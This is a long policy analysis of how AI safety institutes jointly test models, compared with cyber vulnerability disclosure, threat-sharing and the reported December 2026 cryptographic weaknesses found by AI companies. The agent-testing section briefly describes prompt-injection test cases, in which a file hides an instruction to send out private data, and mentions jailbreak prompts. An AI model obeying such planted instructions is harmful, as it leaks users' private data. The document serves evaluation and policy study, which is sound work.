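| Tasks | Maths, reading and multilingual questions | Harmful requests in ten languages | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking challenges |
| How results appear | By institute | By model, without saying which is which | By model, without names |

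The three institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, on public benchmarks. These are fixed sets of questions with agreed ways of scoring the answers. The institutes knew two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but they wanted to compare procedures and did not expect to learn much about the model.

Singapore scored the model at 89.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, while Britain scored it at 94.8% and America at 96.4%. All three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The teams exchanged code and logs and read the model's answers together to find out why the scores differed. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), their software differed in how it extracted the final answer from the text and in how much it let the model write. With those differences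 removed, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

The gap on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, came instead from differences in prompting. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other teams gave it basic ones. On a measure that combines precision and recall, the model scored 82.7 for the Americans, 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for the British. Each score is correct for the prompting effort behind it, so anyone who saw only the British score would have underestimated what the model could do.

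Only the American institute ran the third benchmark, which covers fourteen languages. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But all the worked examples were in English, and members concluded that native speakers could make the comparison fairer. They also discussed registering test designs in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results.

### Ten languages, February 2025

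Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the next exercise, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). The published accounts do not explain why the United States was missing.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The institutes started with 699 English prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules). They translated these into nine other languages, including French, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, which produced more than 6,000 new prompts. Singapore ran the prompts on both models. A third model then judged whether each response was acceptable, and people at the institutes who knew the language judged the same responses.

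Human evaluators judged 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results were generally slightly worse in other languages than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15%. The models did worst at resisting jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of them gave acceptable responses only about half the time. On privacy, however, one model did about 14 percentage points worse in English than in its best other language.

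The judge model was less reliable than the institutes wanted. It disagreed with human annotators in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages, and in 18.9% of cases in Japanese. Its most common error was accepting responses that began with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, it accepted a response that the human annotator had not. The prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named person, and the response mentioned legal considerations but also explained what kind of sample would work.

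The Canadian team translated the prompts for readers in Hong Kong but assessed the responses by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, some of the supposedly malicious requests no longer tested anything malicious. Better software would not solve this problem, because two institutes could agree on what a model said and still disagree about whether it was harmful.

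These results come from a single run in each language, and most languages had few annotators. The work has still had some use outside government. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, cites the exercise when discussing how to test for chemical, biological and cyber risks in several languages.

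### Agents, July 2025

The same nine members then tested AI agents, again without the United States. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) says the aim was to improve methods, not to rank models.

Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the team wrote simulated tools so that an agent could try to send money or email without any real effect. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send out private data. In the last group, the request was innocent but careless, such as asking the agent to post several tweets, one of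 which contained a password. An agent could fail such a task by leaking the password or by refusing to do anything.

In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, agents passed only about 40% of the tasks in English, and the highest pass rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. Some scores in the earlier exercise on conversation had reached 99%, but that exercise covered different models and subjects, so the drop is only suggestive. The two judge models disagreed with people about 23% and 28% of the time, usually because they were too lenient.

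The UK led the other half, on hacking. With Australia and the EU AI Office, it tested two open models on Cybench and Intercode, which are public collections of security challenges. The three agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt, then varied one setting at a time. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, worsened one model's results and hardly affected the other's. More worryingly, the models had run into bugs in the test machines on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have been too low.

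Institutes that did not run the models could still contribute. For instance, Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped read the transcripts, which takes expertise but much less computing power.

There seems to have been no Network-wide exercise since. Japan AISI's list of its international activities, *活動(International)*, includes none between July 2025 and May 2026. Singapore and South Korea did run a smaller test by themselves, which Werner (2026) reported in January in *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage*. The test covered twelve realistic tasks in areas such as customer service, and Singapore AISI found that agents could complete a task while mishandling the data involved.

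### The best-practice document

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first joint guidance, *Best Practice*, in July 2026. *Best Practice* is for third-party evaluators, which are organisations other than the developer that test models for governments or businesses. It covers only existing automated tests, in which software or another model grades the answers.

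Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a model answers graduate-level science questions. The members advise it to first write down why it is running the test and exactly which ability it wants to measure. It should then survey the public benchmarks, reject any that are too easy or too hard, and check whether the model might have seen the questions in training, which would inflate its score.

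The next step is the protocol, which should score every model the same way but need not use the same prompts. Capability elicitation, which means finding out what each model can do at its best, may require the evaluator to prompt each one differently. But an evaluator who keeps adjusting a prompt until the score goes up may have found one that works only on those particular questions.

The members therefore recommend splitting the questions into separate sets. The evaluator looks at two to five questions by hand, uses 70–80% to tune the prompts and settings, and keeps the remaining 20–30% for the final run. It should not look at the final set while tuning.

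The evaluator does a small trial run before the full one to catch errors. It records the model version, the company serving the model, the settings, and whether safeguards were on or off. It also keeps complete logs, because an average score may not reveal problems such as the model finding the answers online or noticing that it was being tested. If another model does the grading, people should check a sample of its decisions. The final figures should include a margin of error.

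Much of this guidance responds to problems in the joint exercises. The rules on elicitation address the kind of gap seen on SQuAD 2.0, the human checks address lenient judge models, and the advice to run several trials addresses the multilingual exercise's reliance on single runs.

But the document does not cover the interpretation of results, or tests of safeguards, AI agents, a model's tendency to behave in certain ways, and the help a model gives a person with a dangerous task. The members also leave open whether cheaper versions of a test are good enough, and what an evaluator with little money should do first. France's institute has since suggested an answer to the second question. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, the evaluator should work out which decision the test will inform and what result would change it, then start with something light. The Network plans to focus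 on agents next.

The United States skipped two rounds of joint testing but did much to shape the method in this document, somewhat as a lead agency shapes a cyber advisory. CAISI hosted the December 2025 meeting in San Diego where members reached a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) noted that this consensus reflected much of CAISI's own work, including its draft guidance on benchmarks, and the Network's document repeatedly refers readers to that draft for details. NIST's announcement also presented CAISI's participation as a way to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

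### Compared with a cyber advisory

The July 2026 advisory on Russian attacks gives instructions to router operators, who can fix the problem. The Network's instructions go to evaluators, who can measure a hazard but usually cannot remove it. The developer that could retrain the model and the business deciding whether to use it have to wait for the evaluators' results.

The router advice is also more specific, with steps such as switching off Smart Install that an administrator either takes or doesn't. Evaluators mostly have to document and justify their choices, because the right setting depends on what they want to learn. According to a footnote, even the percentages for splitting the questions are a rule of thumb.

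This affects how anyone could check whether people followed the advice. An outside company can scan the internet for routers with Smart Install still switched on. A reader of an evaluation report can check whether it gives the model version, the number of trials and the margin of error. Only the logs might show whether the evaluator looked at the final questions while tuning, and the Network asks evaluators to keep the logs but not to publish them.

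The method should remain useful, since keeping some questions back for the final run will be good practice for as long as anyone tunes prompts. Particular benchmarks become outdated sooner, as GSM8K had by 2024. A finding about a model that runs on its developer's servers may stop applying as soon as the developer replaces the model. Findings about downloadable models could last longer, because people keep using old copies, just as they keep using old routers. The institutes would still have to publish faster than they have. The full report on the multilingual exercise came out in July 2025, five months after the first results.

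### Whether method has to come first

One can see this record as necessary groundwork. Three capable institutes ran the same easy maths test on the same public model, and their scores differed by more than six points until they compared code. If they had first issued a joint warning about biological weapons, a developer could have challenged it by pointing to such differences. On this view, common methods do for AI what MITRE's numbering of software flaws did for cyber security, and the institutes can issue joint warnings once they all measure the same thing.

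A less charitable reading is that papers about method let the institutes cooperate without telling each other anything awkward. The members anonymised the results even for models that anyone can download. Their joint guidance omits safeguards, agents and help with dangerous tasks, the subjects on which a government would most want another's findings. Some of this has an innocent explanation, since automated question-and-answer tests are probably the easiest to standardise and, as the Network points out, likely to be among the first that a new evaluator runs. Still, two years of joint work have produced very little that a minister could act on.

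How closely institutes need to agree on testing methods depends on what their joint warning claims. Suppose a model broke into a test network in 45% of attempts in London and 55% in Singapore. Both institutes would have good reason to warn about the model despite the ten-point gap. But the gap would matter a great deal if a law restricted models that succeeded more than half the time, or if the institutes wanted to say which of two similar models was more dangerous.

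Cyber agencies have also published joint guidance without first agreeing on a common method. The central claim of the April 2026 advisory rested on one agency's judgment, and the Five Eyes agencies issued their June statement on AI without citing any measurements. Their governments trusted one another enough to allow this, but members of the Network may not have that level of trust.

The argument that the institutes need to lay groundwork before issuing joint warnings was convincing in 2024, when they had barely worked together. It still holds for tests of AI agents, where judge models' grades differ from people's about a quarter of the time and bugs can invalidate a large share of the failed tasks. But it is now hard to accept as a reason not to warn about the most obvious hazards, because the institutes know which details they need to exchange to understand each other's results and could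 include them in a joint warning.

### What an advisory about one model would contain

Such an advisory would have to identify the model more precisely than its brand name does. The Network's list of things to record is a good start, and includes the version, the company serving it, the settings and the state of the safeguards. For a downloadable model, the institutes could also publish a digital fingerprint of the file, so anyone could check whether their copy matched.

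It would then describe the hazard, giving the number of attempts, the success rate, the margin of error and a comparison, such as how well people manage with only an internet search. It would leave out the prompts and any dangerous output. It would also need labels that cyber advisories lack, showing which institutes ran the test, which repeated it and which only reviewed the report.

The instructions would differ by reader. The developer might need to strengthen a safeguard, a hosting company might need to limit access, and a business might need to stop using the model for certain tasks. Because models change, the advisory would also need to include a review date and the conditions under which the institutes would withdraw it.

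No joint advisory of this kind seems to have appeared yet. The June 2026 statement comes closest in tone, but it names no model and gives no results. CAISI has assessed individual models such as GLM-5.2, but it did so alone.

The June statement may have been specific enough for most defenders without naming the model, since a hospital should patch its systems quickly whichever model an attacker uses. The name matters more to organisations that run the model themselves, and it would help others judge how soon they need to act, especially if anyone can download the model. With biological hazards, the public can do almost nothing with a warning, while a malicious reader would learn which model to try. The developer and a few other governments need to know, and a public document is a poor way to tell them.

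## Sharing a software vulnerability before it is public

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the established way in cyber security to tell a few people about a vulnerability before it is made public. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes it in *CVD in a Nutshell* as a process in which participants keep asking what to do about the vulnerability and who else needs to know, until the answers are "nothing" and "nobody".

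### From discovery to public notice

Suppose a researcher in Rotterdam discovers that anyone on the internet can take control of a router made by a Japanese company without a password. The researcher writes to the company privately, explains how the flaw works and perhaps attaches a proof of concept, a short program that triggers it. The company reproduces the problem and starts working on a fix.

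If the company does not answer, the researcher can turn to a coordinator such as CISA. Through its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, CISA collects and analyses the report, works out a fix or workaround with the company, gives users time to apply it where possible, and then publishes the vulnerability. It may publish after 45 days if the company does not respond.

The flaw also needs a shared name, so it gets a number on MITRE's Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, whose American funding nearly lapsed in 2025. A number such as CVE-2026-12345 consists of a year and a serial number. Hundreds of organisations, many of them software suppliers, can issue numbers as "CVE Numbering Authorities". They can reserve a number for the people working on a flaw to use while it is still secret, and fill in the public record later.

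The flaw then gets a severity score, usually on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The score depends on set questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over the internet, needs a password, or has to trick a user into clicking something. The flaw the Rotterdam researcher found would probably score above 9, which counts as critical. The score doesn't measure the risk to a particular owner, which also depends on where the router sits and what it protects.

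The embargo lasts from the private report until publication. Its length is a compromise, because early publication leaves owners with no fix, while a long delay gives attackers time to find the flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, normally gives suppliers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details.

Ideally, the fix, the supplier's advisory and the CVE record all come out together. Attackers can then compare the old software with the new to see what changed, which endangers owners who have not installed the fix. If attacks follow, CISA can add the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. A flaw that attackers exploit before a fix is available is called a "zero-day", and the supplier may have to publish a warning and a temporary workaround while it works on the fix.

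### The July 2026 guide for suppliers

Sharing a vulnerability before it is public goes smoothly only if the supplier wants to hear about its mistakes. CISA and its American, British, Dutch and Japanese partners tell suppliers how to receive vulnerability reports in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026).

A supplier should first publish a policy that explains what researchers may test and how to report what they find. The agencies want the policy to be open to anyone, whatever their age or nationality, although sanctions may rule some people out. They also want the scope of testing to be as wide as possible, since attackers will not respect its limits. The supplier can still forbid harmful acts such as installing malware or changing data. Because researchers have faced legal threats for this kind of work, the supplier should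 also offer "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the policy in good faith.

Suppliers should acknowledge a report within a set time, such as two or three business days. They should keep reports out of the customer support queue, where staff may overlook them or disclose them by accident. The agencies advise suppliers to let the researcher check the fix and to look for the same kind of mistake elsewhere in the product. Suppliers should request CVE numbers even for flaws their own staff discovered.

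The agencies reject silent fixes, in which a supplier repairs a flaw without mentioning it in the release notes. Customers then have no reason to hurry, and fewer install the update. The agencies also reject blanket non-disclosure agreements, and warn suppliers to check that any outside "bug bounty" programme, which pays researchers for reporting flaws, does not impose them. They say advisories should be available without payment or a login. A footnote makes an exception for software made for governments, whose suppliers should disclose flaws privately.

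The agencies prefer a negotiable embargo period to a universal deadline. They warn that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find the flaw independently. They also warn that every additional participant makes a leak more likely.

Suppliers can ignore much of this advice, although the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires them to have a disclosure policy and a CISA directive requires the same of American federal agencies. Suppliers' limited capacity may be a harder problem than their unwillingness. In the week the guide came out, *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reported that maintainers were struggling with the volume of AI-generated reports. Acknowledging a report within three days is demanding for a volunteer who maintains a software library in the evenings, though not for Microsoft. The agencies concede that expectations differ for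 open-source maintainers but don't say what an overwhelmed maintainer should do.

### Where allied agencies come in

The Rotterdam researcher may not know whom to contact in Japan, or may get no reply to an email in English. The Dutch centre can pass the report to its Japanese counterpart, JPCERT/CC, which can approach the manufacturer in Japanese. Coordinators are even more useful when several companies use the same faulty component. If one company releases a fix early, attackers can study it to learn how to attack the others, so somebody has to arrange a common release date. *Establishing a Global Community of Practice on Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (CVD)* (Tommo and Murphy, 2025) presents a plan by JPCERT/CC and CISA to bring such coordinators together internationally.

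Agencies also warn one another when attacks have already begun. They can do this without explaining the flaw by sending indicators of compromise, such as the addresses an attacker uses. A partner can search its networks for these traces without learning how to carry out the attack. This is useful only for a time, because the indicators go out of date.

The sender usually labels the message under the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) to show how widely recipients may share it.

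| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals to whom the sender gave it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The labels are quick to apply, and using them requires no security clearance. They have no legal force of their own, and people follow them largely because a recipient who is careless with information can expect to receive less of it in future. Originator control is stricter because secrecy laws usually back it.

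That protection has a drawback for countries outside the group. If the NSA told Britain's NCSC about a flaw in a firewall that Swedish hospitals used, the NCSC could not warn Sweden until the NSA agreed. The NSA might have a good reason to refuse, such as protecting the source of its information, but the hospitals would still be exposed.

### What sharing achieves

Most evidence on sharing is about indicators, because organisations exchange them in large numbers on platforms that keep records. One such platform is MISP, open-source software that NATO uses. *Efficient collective action for tackling time-critical cybersecurity threats* (Gillard, Percia David and colleagues, 2023) studied the copy run by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. Each "event" on it describes a threat, and members add indicators and labels until somebody marks the description complete. By February 2022,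 485 organisations had contributed 39,639 events containing about nine million pieces of information.

The researchers used regression to find out what helps members complete a description sooner. This statistical method estimates how one factor relates to an outcome while holding other measured factors constant. Complicated threats took longer. Members finished sooner when more organisations took part and had more experience of completing events. Combining information from different contributors and dividing the work into fairly self-contained groups were also associated with faster completion.

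About three-quarters of the platform's 1,908 member organisations had shared no events with the whole community, and ten organisations had supplied two-thirds of the total. Members that shared nothing this way may still have used the information or shared it in private groups that the researchers could not observe, but the number of members is still a poor measure of how much a network shares.

Gillard and colleagues also found that the average completion time fell over the years, and more quickly from the end of 2019. Part of this decline may be an artefact of the data ending on 8 February 2022. An event from early January 2022 could count as complete only if members finished it within about five weeks, while they had ten years to finish an event from 2012. Only 57% of events were marked "complete", so many slow recent cases could be missing from the average.

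The study also cannot show that sharing stopped attacks, because it measures how fast members described threats. It doesn't prove that extra participants sped up the work either, since a threat that leaves plenty of evidence might both attract more organisations and be easier to describe. It seems plausible that more contributors help with indicators, which members want to spread, but with an embargoed flaw, each new contributor could also leak it.

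### The suspected leak at Microsoft

Microsoft faces this trade-off every month. Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), it gives security companies technical details of flaws shortly before releasing the fixes, so that their products can recognise attacks as soon as the flaws become public.

In May 2025, a researcher at a hacking contest in Berlin demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing an organisation's documents. Microsoft released fixes for the underlying flaws on 8 July. In a blog post later that month, it reported that attackers had tried to exploit the flaws as early as 7 July, and it identified three groups based in China among the attackers. The fixes were incomplete, and attackers who got around them broke into hundreds of organisations in July.

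The date of the first attempts made people suspect a leak. Attackers often learn about a flaw by studying its fix, but they could not have done that before 8 July. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which ran the contest, told Reuters that MAPP members had received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Bloomberg then reported that Microsoft was investigating whether the attackers had learned of the flaws through MAPP.

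Microsoft does not seem to have published a conclusion. The attackers could have found the flaws independently or learned about them some other way after the contest. But the suspicion was reasonable, because information had leaked from the programme before. In 2012, Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its non-disclosure agreement over a flaw in Windows.

Microsoft changed the programme in August 2025 without publicly blaming any member. It told Bloomberg that companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government would no longer receive proof-of-concept code. They would instead get a more general written description at the same time as the fix. The restriction covers China, where a 2021 rule requires suppliers to report flaws in their products to a ministry within 48 hours.

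This response is sensible even if nobody leaked anything in July. A security company might fully intend to respect Microsoft's terms and still face a legal demand for the information, and a TLP label would not protect the information from that demand. However, the affected companies' customers get protection later, including those who have nothing to do with the Chinese government.

### When a government keeps a flaw secret

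Western governments also keep some flaws secret, because the NSA and GCHQ spy as well as defend, and both jobs often involve the same software. A flaw in a popular phone could let an agency read a terrorist's messages, but it could also let a foreign agency read a minister's. Telling the manufacturer so it can fix the flaw would protect both the minister's phone and the terrorist's.

The United States decides whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat within the NSA, and other agencies say whether they have an interest. A board drawn from intelligence, military, law enforcement and civilian departments then weighs the flaw's value for spying against the harm it could do, considering how many people use the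 product and how likely others are to find the flaw. Members vote if they cannot reach consensus, and each year they reconsider any flaw they have kept secret.

Britain has a similar process, which GCHQ described publicly in 2018. The head of the NCSC chairs the committee that oversees it, so someone whose main job is defence has the final say in disputed cases.

Sharing among allies can make disclosure harder. Under the American rules, agreements with foreign partners or companies can restrict what the government does with a flaw. An ally that shares a flaw under originator control can therefore stop the United States from telling the manufacturer, even if the American board would prefer to.

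The best-known failure involved EternalBlue, a tool the NSA built to exploit a flaw in Windows. Thieves obtained it, and Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the NSA. The thieves published the tool in April. In May, criminals or state hackers used it in WannaCry, an attack that spread around the world. The attack forced British hospitals to cancel appointments, so the NSA's decision to keep the flaw secret seriously harmed one of America's closest allies.

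In 2015, the NSA said it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. The figure does not show how long the agency used those flaws before disclosing them. The remaining 9% could also include the most dangerous ones, since a flaw that gives access to millions of computers is valuable to spies as well as dangerous to everyone else. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) argues that the American process is biased.

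### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Soghoian was writing about one or more flaws that don't fit the usual process well. Much of the internet's encryption relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. For instance, a computer can multiply two very large prime numbers instantly but would need an impractically long time to recover them from the product. Because a large quantum computer could reverse some of these calculations, NIST has issued "post-quantum" standards based on different mathematics.

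On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each company's researchers had independently discovered weaknesses in some cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. Both discoveries came from tests of unreleased models. Because the mathematics itself is at fault, no single supplier can issue a fix. Everyone who uses an affected method has to replace it, which can take a large organisation years. The post-quantum standards do not have these weaknesses.

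The US government knew about the discovery long before the public did. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking privately with the NSA and CAISI since the summer. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told journalists on 3 December that the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, does not give a date for that briefing, but the classified channel suggests it came before the public warning.

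| Date | Who learned something | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| From summer 2026 | NSA and CAISI | AI companies were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption |
| Unknown, by 3 December | Britain's NCSC | Someone had made a new and valid discovery |
| 2 December | The public | Unnamed AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some cryptography in use |
| 3 December | The public | The discovery was separate from research that Anthropic had just published |
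| 5 December | The public | Anthropic and OpenAI had each found weaknesses |

Eight technology companies, including Apple and Microsoft, endorsed the American warning on the day it appeared, so they must have had some notice beforehand, though perhaps only of the advice and not of the discoveries.

No other ally has been publicly identified as receiving a briefing. Australia, Canada and New Zealand may well have had one, since the Five Eyes have channels for such briefings and agencies rarely announce classified conversations. It is harder to guess whether Germany or Japan was briefed. They are outside the partnership, but their banks and ministries rely on much the same cryptography as everyone else.

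The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, and neither they nor the agencies have named the affected algorithms. Whitehouse declined to say whether the threat involved quantum computers and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. This is how originator control looks from outside, with the NCSC able to vouch for the discovery and advise the British public but leaving the American details to the Americans.

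### Confusion after a partial warning

An ordinary advisory gives readers a CVE number, a list of affected products and a fix, but readers got very little of this on 2 December. In their joint statement, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". But *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods.

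The two messages are compatible, since a weakness that nobody can exploit this year may still justify starting a slow replacement now. But they were easy to misread, particularly because Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the new post-quantum standards two days earlier. Readers could not tell whether the NSA meant that research or something else. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes security experts struggling to judge how serious the threat was while the price of Bitcoin plunged.

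NIST (2026), which sets the civilian standards, did not issue its own statement until the evening of 3 December. By then Whitehouse had cleared up the main ambiguity by telling journalists that the discovery concerned algorithms in current use. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. VandeHei reports that the NSA had gone public sooner than even the companies expected, which may explain some of the disorder.

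The allies also gave different advice. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own migration forward to the first half of 2027, and the NSA called for immediate acceleration on sensitive networks. The NCSC kept its existing timetable, under which British organisations should move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, but Whitehouse stressed that these deadlines were not optional and pointed out that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. The agencies may have been addressing different audiences. A British bank with American customers could reasonably wonder which date to plan for, and the agencies would have had to settle that question in a joint advisory.

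### The reported request to pause research

Some weeks before the public warning, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography work and confine any further research to a small team coordinating closely with the agency, the New York Times reported (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reports a request to pause, and says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. On 8 December the NSA said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The companies did not mention a pause in their joint statement.

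Under an embargo, researchers keep working but delay publication, whereas a pause also delays the discovery. The case for a pause rests largely on the risk of theft. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. If a company cannot keep intruders out, they can steal a discovery it has kept secret, but not a method that nobody has worked out.

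The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made the opposing argument that week, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. She favours careful disclosure but argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies add that finding weaknesses early gives defenders more time, and that cryptographers trust a system only after repeated attempts to break it have failed. Soghoian agrees that stopping the research would be unwise and would not work.

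Anthropic and OpenAI have an obvious interest in continuing, but the facts support them. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, so a third laboratory could probably do the same, and it might not be American or inclined to report what it found. The July guide, which the NSA itself signed, warns that attackers may likewise discover ordinary flaws during a long embargo. A short pause while a company secures its systems could still be worthwhile, but a long one would mostly hold back the researchers who report their findings.

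It is harder to decide how much to publish, because full details would help attackers at once, while many defenders would need years to replace the affected algorithms. But unless the algorithms are named, organisations cannot tell which systems to replace first, and outside cryptographers cannot check the reassurance that there is no immediate threat. Soghoian proposes briefing cryptographers, letting them speak, and having NIST speak for the government instead of the NSA. The government could also name the affected algorithms before releasing full details, though the names alone would show a capable adversary where to look.

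An embargo on a router flaw normally ends when the fix is ready. Here the replacement standards already exist, but millions of organisations still have to adopt them. Neither the companies nor the NSA has said how much adoption they need to see before publishing the rest.

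## Sharing AI evaluation results and model access before release

Britain heard about the cryptographic weaknesses through an existing classified channel. AI institutes have fewer established ways to share alarming findings about unreleased models. If the British institute learned, three weeks before an American company launched a model, that the model could break into hospital networks without human help, Canada's institute and the rest of the Network would want to know. But the company would have provided access voluntarily, and it might not do so for its next model if competitors heard about this one early.

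### Two questions to ask before sharing

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes a way to sort such information. The proposal is for the British and American institutes, which see more than the others because leading AI companies operate in their countries. It starts with information that would be worth sharing, perhaps because it would help other institutes agree on a risk, trust the sender more or avoid repeating work. The sender then asks two questions:

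1. Does the information include proprietary or otherwise sensitive research?
2. If it leaked, could it help someone build more capable AI or increase risks to national security?

If the answer to both questions is no, the institute should share the information with the whole Network by default. If either answer is yes, it should hold the information back for now, although it might still tell a trusted ally. If neither answer is yes but at least one is unclear, it should decide case by case.

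| Tier | Default | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Share with the Network | Evaluation software, testing standards, definitions of an AI incident, lessons on running an institute |
| "Gray area" | Decide case by case | Test results shared after release, detailed test methods, capability forecasts, unfinished research |
| "High trust" | Keep from the Network, perhaps tell an ally | Test results shared before release, access to the unreleased model, model weights, reports of cyber attacks on AI companies |

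The British institute can easily justify sharing Inspect, its software for running evaluations. The institute wrote it, so it contains no company's secrets, and it is already open source. An attacker gains little from it because it runs tests without supplying dangerous questions. Sharing is harder to justify if the institute adds the questions and the prompting techniques that got the most out of a model. Thurnherr counts those as detailed test methods, which belong in the gray area. Sharing even harmless tools could also create what Thurnherr calls a research "monoculture", in which every institute tests the same way and they may all miss the same problem.

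A test result is less sensitive once the model is on sale, because competitors can buy access and run their own tests. The developer might still object if an institute told nine other governments exactly how the model's safeguards had failed, and a malicious reader might learn which attacks were promising. These risks depend largely on how much detail the institute shares. It could probably report that a model completed half of a simulated attack, but it would have to consider more carefully whether to share the transcripts.

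The hospital finding falls in the highest tier. Sharing it before the launch would reveal to competitors what the company was about to sell, and it could help a rival state catch up. Thurnherr would therefore not share the finding or access to the model with the Network.

This is a sensible default, but both questions are only about the harm a leak could do. Thurnherr rates the benefits of each kind of information separately, and once either answer is yes, those benefits don't affect how the information is sorted. The hospital finding would be treated the same whether the launch was three weeks or two years away, and whether the model could break into one hospital or most of them. An institute would also need to ask what its partners could do with the information in the time available.

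Thurnherr also expects the tiers to change. They depend heavily on the institutes' need to stay on good terms with companies, which would matter less to a government that gained the power to demand models. Finer categories would also help, since a result about biological weapons may be far more sensitive than one about arithmetic.

### Why a dangerous capability is not like a software flaw

A hospital in Toronto can patch its own routers, but only the American company that developed a model can make that model worse at hacking. The company may be reluctant to remove the ability altogether, because hospital staff can use the same skill to find weaknesses in their own systems.

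A company that runs a model on its own servers has one advantage over a router manufacturer. It can change the model for everyone at once, while the manufacturer has to wait for thousands of owners to act. An institute that finds a problem in such a model should tell the company first, but the benefit of telling anyone else is less clear.

Jailbreaks are closer to ordinary software flaws, since someone finds and reports a trick and the developer tries to block it. But blocking one trick may leave others. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it suspected no model could yet resist jailbreaks perfectly. If so, an embargo that lasted until the safeguards were sound might never end.

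The evidence is also harder to share. To show what a model can do, testers may have to develop instructions and tools that bring out its most dangerous abilities. Thurnherr warns that if these leak, they could help someone misuse existing or future models. The sending institute may therefore have to share its conclusion but withhold its method. Its partners would then have to trust the conclusion, even though institutes have got noticeably different scores from the same model.

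The strongest argument for sharing results before release is that allies can prepare for a model even if they cannot fix it. Thurnherr similarly notes that reports of cyber attacks on AI companies could help other institutes prepare for misuse of a stolen model. A planned release is easier to prepare for because it has a date. If Canada's government knew that a much better hacking model would be on sale in three weeks, it could tell hospitals to patch their exposed systems first and make sure its incident response teams were available. It would need to know the launch date, the kind of attack, roughly how capable the model was and who would be able to use it, but it would not need to see any prompts.

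Preparation works best against cyber attacks, because defenders usually have a backlog of known flaws to fix. Three weeks' notice would help less with a model that made biological weapons easier to produce. A health ministry could alert its laboratories, but it could not stockpile a vaccine in that time.

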